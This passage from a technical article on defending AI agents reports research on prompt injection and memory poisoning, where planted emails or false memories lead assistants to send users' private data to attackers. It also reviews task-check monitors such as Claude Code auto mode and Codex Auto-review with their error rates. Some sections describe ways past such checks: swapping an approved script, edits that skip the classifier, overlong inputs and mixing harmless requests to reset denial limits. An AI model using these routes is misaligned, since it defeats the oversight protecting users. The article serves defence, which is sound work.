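Das and colleagues measured how long such an attack can last. They sent a malicious email to a simulated assistant, ran it through 100 harmless sessions, and then had the user discuss a sensitive subject such as tax. The attack succeeded if the assistant emailed the user's private details to the attacker. This happened in 80% to 100% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory, and in 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini. An automated attacker had revised the emails beforehand, so these rates reflect a determined adversary.

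A strict task check might well have blocked those emails, because sending tax details to a stranger doesn't help answer a tax question. False memories about what the user wants are harder to catch, because they change what appears to serve the user. If an agent falsely remembers that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address, the upload looks like part of any export request.

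*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested false memories of this kind on six models. When the user's later request was related to the memory, the system retrieved it 94% to 98% of the time in tasks that involved taking actions. Once retrieved, it led the agent to do what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases. When the request was unrelated, the system retrieved it only 13% to 18% of the time. The paper found that false memories worked best when they looked like useful context, because the agent could follow them while still appearing to do the user's task.

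Saving the false memory was the main obstacle. When the models controlled their own memory, the attack got these action-related memories saved 97.0% of the time with GPT-5.4 but only 6.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In tests on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, 24 of 25 attacks worked on each site. The team had chosen attacks that had already succeeded, so these tests confirm that the problem exists in real products but don't show how common it is.

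### Controls on memory

Warning a model not to save anything from outside content protects some models better than others. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to improve such a warning. The improved warning cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 saved false memories about the user's preferences and behaviour from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the warning raised the rate to 64.6%. The rate stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

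Das and colleagues tested controls that software can enforce. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that searches past conversations for relevant passages. Benign utility is the average over seven kinds of task, and the last column shows whether the agent failed completely at any of them.

| Control | Attack success rate after 100 sessions | Benign utility | Failed completely at a kind of task? |
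|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | No |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | No |
| Save nothing once the agent has read untrusted content | 5% | 71% | Yes |
| Limit each saved passage to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | No |
| Label memories by source, and block sending after untrusted content enters a session | 0% | 71% | Yes |

Saving only the user's messages looks best here, but it doesn't suit every system. It made the GPT-5-mini agent fail completely at one or more kinds of task. Das and colleagues also consider it unsound for agents that write their own memories through a tool, as Copilot does, because planted text can influence what the agent writes.

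Some memory systems use a separate program to decide what to save after the conversation. A task check on the agent's own tool calls would miss what that program saves, so the developer would need a control inside the memory system. Rehberger recommends that an assistant save a memory automatically only if the user clearly asked for it, and otherwise suggest the memory for approval. In the Copilot case, the user would have had a chance to reject the strange preference about passwords. This relies on the user reading the suggestion, and a plausible false preference would be easier to approve by mistake.

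The right control depends on the agent's work. If sending were blocked after an agent read untrusted content, the invoice agent would need approval for every email to Dana, because it always reads an invoice first. Preventing it from saving anything to memory after reading an invoice would barely affect its work, because it doesn't need to remember one invoice to summarise the next. This wouldn't correct a false total, but it would keep a poisoned invoice from affecting later summaries.

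## Running the check in a deployed agent

To deploy a task check, a developer places it between the agent's proposed action and the tool, decides what the check may read, sorts actions by how much harm they could do, chooses what happens after a rejection, and logs the result. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all offer such checks but have made these choices differently.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) introduced Google's User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that approves or vetoes each action of Chrome's browsing agent. Microsoft's *Task adherence* documents an Azure service that developers can call from their own agents. Anthropic's auto mode reviews actions in its coding agent, Claude Code, and became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. OpenAI's Auto-review similarly reviews Codex's requests to act outside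 its sandbox, the restricted environment where it normally works. Auto mode and Auto-review mainly look for dangerous actions that the user didn't authorise, so a harmless but irrelevant action can pass.

### Putting the check before the tool

The check has to approve the exact call that runs. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a program that approves an agent's commands and file changes. An early version verified only the agent's description of an action, so an agent could get a script approved and then swap it for another. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse old approvals. Jing fixed both faults by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file and letting the agent use it once. For the invoice agent, an approval should cover one email with one set of recipients.

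A check also can't catch actions that are never sent to it. Auto mode allows file edits inside the user's project without consulting its classifier, the model that judges actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 253 state-changing actions and found that 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits of this kind. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file.

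Permissions that users set earlier can also let commands skip the check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules so that the most dangerous commands are still checked.

### What the checker may read

Giving the checker only the user's request and the proposed action exposes it to little of the attacker's text, but also leaves it with little information about why the agent needs the action.

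Chrome's Critic is built with this limitation. It receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same design. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the explanations are left out because an agent could use them to talk the classifier into a bad decision. Including the explanations and results also made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. When the user's messages were removed as well, the classifier caught the most dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

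The drawback is that the classifier can't tell where a value came from. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. The invoice agent has the same problem, because the request gives Dana's name but not the address in the proposed email.

OpenAI and Microsoft give their checkers more context. The reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* reads relevant tool results and can look things up itself, though it rarely does. Microsoft's service takes the agent's tool list and message history, including messages from tools. Both checkers could match Dana's address to a contact list the agent had read, but planted text can also reach them directly.

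Another option is to give the checker facts that ordinary software has established. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents with a system called CAPER. It runs each proposed command in a copy of the workspace with no network access, records which files the command changes and what it tries to send, and gives a language model a short report of these effects. CAPER keeps the changes if the model approves and otherwise restores the earlier state.

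The team tested it on 102 tasks where a script or program secretly damages a file, and on 102 harmless twins with the same request and command:

| What the model reads | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The command and the whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The command and its effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| The command, its effects and the whole conversation | 7.8% | 1.0% |

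Seeing the effects helped the model tell the two groups apart, while more conversation only made it more suspicious. These cases are fairly easy once the effects are visible, since hardly anyone wants a build script to delete their source code. There was also no attacker trying to make the report misleading.

Nobody can rehearse sending an email in this way, but software can fetch Dana's entry from the contact list and show it to the checker next to the proposed recipient. Anthropic has made a similar change to auto mode, which now shows the classifier whether a repository is public before the agent sends code there.

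### Sorting actions by consequence

Checking every action equally strictly wastes time on harmless ones. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, grade calls that a task doesn't need by whether their effects can be undone and whether they reach anyone besides the user. The examples here apply their grades to the invoice agent:

| Consequence | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, affects only the user | 1 | Reading an unrelated file, saving a draft |
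| Reversible, affects someone else | 3 | Adding a meeting to Dana's calendar |
| Irreversible, affects only the user | 9 | Permanently deleting a file |
| Irreversible, affects someone else or moves money | 27 | Sending an email or a payment |

Sharma and colleagues use the weights to score how much unnecessary access a defence still allows. A developer could also use them to decide which calls need the strictest check. An email to Dana and an email to a stranger get the same weight, so the task check still has to tell them apart.

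Grading read actions as low risk is safe only if the agent can't pass on what it reads. Chrome limits URLs written by the model to known public ones, because a URL can carry data out.

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a layer that allows a call, sends it to a person for review, or blocks it. They ran the agent OpenClaw on a real server with live test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet, and attacked it in 169 ways. Without the layer, 10.7% to 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

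Attacks posted in group chats succeeded every time, because OpenClaw labelled messages from other group members as messages from the user. The same mistake would undermine a checker that trusts the user's messages, so a developer has to make sure that only messages from the real user are labelled as the user's.

The defence first searches incoming text for typical injection phrases. It then checks each proposed call against fixed rules, using factors such as the type of tool, the call's arguments, its estimated cost and whether the agent has already accessed sensitive data. If several rules apply, it follows the strictest. Zhao and colleagues added seven rules for their own setup, covering areas such as wallet files, firewall settings and email.

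With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the defence sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

The zero is limited evidence of protection because the team wrote the rules for the attacks in its own benchmark and counted calls sent for review as stopped, even though a reviewer might have approved them. The low review rate may not hold in other deployments, since the custom rules didn't cover many of the tools in the ordinary tasks. One of those rules usually sends email access for review, so an agent that only emails invoice summaries would probably need approval on most runs. The listed inputs to the rules don't include the user's request, so this layer sorts calls by risk and would work best alongside a task check.

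### Responding to a failed check

Most of the products block the call and tell the agent why, as Task Shield does, instead of ending the run. Auto mode adds an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that inside OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. If planted text has taken over the conversation, replanning with a fresh agent, as APEX does, is safer than giving feedback to the old one.

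Letting the agent act first and undo harmful changes afterwards works badly. Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. On the hidden-damage tasks, 35.3% of YoloFS runs ended in harm. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the 102 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm.

Feedback also gives a hijacked agent more attempts, so the products limit them. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user, or ends the process if nobody is there to ask. Auto-review stops after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Any approved action resets the count of consecutive denials, so without the second limit an agent could keep going by mixing harmless requests with harmful ones.

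The checker should never approve a few kinds of action, whatever justification it is given. Anthropic has such "hard denies" for sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. OpenAI lets the user override a denial for one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer can still refuse.

The developer also has to decide what happens when the checker returns no verdict. Microsoft's service returns an error if its input exceeds 100,000 characters, which could happen in a long run. If the agent's software treated errors as approval, an attacker might get past the check by planting a very long document.

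### Asking the user

Sending every doubtful action to the user works poorly, because people stop reading prompts that they see all day. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would, but that doesn't explain why the rejection rate fell as sessions went on.

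Frequent prompts also lead people to switch off the protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

People do seem to pay attention to less routine questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Judging a plan differs from judging a command, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an agent should ask rarely and about something the user can evaluate. Chrome's agent is supposed to ask before purchases, payments, messages and visits to certain sensitive sites. If the invoice agent asked for confirmation of every email, the user would soon approve them by reflex, but might stop to consider a question about an invoice total that doesn't match the order.

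Software should build the approval question from the proposed call. If the agent writes the question, planted text can influence the wording, and the user might approve "send the summary" without seeing that the call includes a second recipient.

### Published error rates

Parker and Berschadski give no error rates for Chrome's Critic, and Microsoft's documentation gives none for Task Adherence. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some for their own checks:

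| Check | Test | Harmful actions missed | Other actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by staff | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that overstepped the request | 17% | – |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | – | 0.9% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions that overstepped the request | 9.7% | – |
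| Auto-review | Synthetic injections, three kinds of attack | 0.7% | – |
| Auto-review | Synthetic injections, all kinds of attack | 9.8% | – |

The two companies used different tests, so the table can't show which check is better. The auto mode figures date from its launch, and the classifier has changed since. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

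Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence for the check itself because only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the same models without it. The Codex result shows the value of a check more clearly. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

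The attackers had optimised their texts against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models in the test. Willison (2026) would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for Claude Code users, but wants more independent confirmation.

Independent results on harder cases are much worse. Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code requests that left the target or the acceptable risk unclear, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Even among the actions its classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The test took place in April 2026, before several improvements, and the requests were deliberately ambiguous. But people do write vague requests, and attackers can exploit the ambiguity.

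### Limits that hold when the check fails

A check that misses even a few percent of attacks needs other limits behind it. Jing measured the effect of adding a sandbox, using a benchmark of dangerous system commands and attempts to disguise them. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time with no controls, 30.8% with the approval system but no sandbox, and 7.7% with a sandbox enforced by the operating system as well. The full system also blocked 11.1% of harmless tasks. Part of the sandbox's behaviour was modelled, and real runs gave a similar total but often gave different results on individual cases.

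Narrow credentials, which stopped every out-of-task request in Hagverdiyev's tests, are probably the most useful limit for the invoice agent. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend that an agent never get a record its user couldn't open, and that software refuse any tool call that no rule allows. But a survey by SANS (2026) found that 74% of organisations run agents that need their own credentials, and that 92% don't replace those credentials at least every 90 days.

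Restricting destinations limits where stolen data can go. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has network access turned off by default. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a setup for the company's own staff in which Codex can reach a list of expected destinations and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Chrome is building one list of sites an agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, though the first version tracked only the second list.

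Making actions reversible helps with files and databases. Specialists recommend keeping backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them. A sent email can't be taken back, but the mail server could hold each message for a few minutes so that someone can cancel it.

### Keeping a log

The log should record the action the agent proposed, the checker's input, decision and reasons, and the action that was carried out. Software outside the agent has to write the log, because the agent's account may leave out the attack. Chrome shows the user a work log as the agent acts, but this helps only if someone watches it.

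Logs can lose records without anyone noticing. In Jing's tests, 9.66% of records disappeared when two processes wrote to the log at once, and 31.32% when eight did. A developer running many agents should therefore compare the number of executed calls with the number of records.

Past decisions also show where to adjust the system. If the same routine request keeps coming up for review, OpenAI recommends adding a narrow permission for it instead of making the reviewer more lenient.

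### A configuration for the invoice agent

The configuration below uses fixed rules wherever the user's request determines whether an action is allowed. The language-model checker decides only whether the agent may read extra material, such as a second file the invoice refers to, and it doesn't receive the invoice's text. Rules like those described earlier cover the added payment and the copy to a stranger, and ordinary code compares the total with the purchase order, which the supplier can't edit. The time limits and the number of denials are starting points that a developer should adjust after testing.

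```
TASK
  Summarise the invoice the user named and email the summary to Dana

CHECK
  When it runs      after each proposed call, before the tool runs
  Approval covers   this exact call, once
  Checker reads     the user's request, the proposed call, and the
                    file's name, owner and folder
  Checker never     the invoice, other tool results,
  reads             the agent's explanations
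  Error or timeout  block

RULES
  Read the named invoice              allow
  Look up Dana in the contact list    allow
  Read another file in the folder     checker decides
  Send an email                       allow only if

"to" is Dana's listed address

no copies, no attachments

total matches purchase order
  Everything else, including          block
  payments, web pages and memory

AFTER A FAILED CHECK
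  Blocked call      tell the agent which rule failed, without
                    quoting the invoice, and let it continue
  Total differs     hold the email and show the user both totals
  No order found    hold the email and ask the user for the total
  3 blocks in a     end the run and tell the user
  row, or 10 total

LIMITS OUTSIDE THE CHECK
  Files             read-only access to the invoice folder
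  Purchase orders   readable by the comparison code, not the agent
  Email account     can send only inside the company
  Payments          no credentials
  Network           off, except the mail server
  Sending           mail server holds each email for 5 minutes

LOG (the agent can't read or change it)
  The request, every proposed call with all its arguments, what the
  checker read, the decision and reason, the user's answers, and the
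  mail server's own record of what it sent
```
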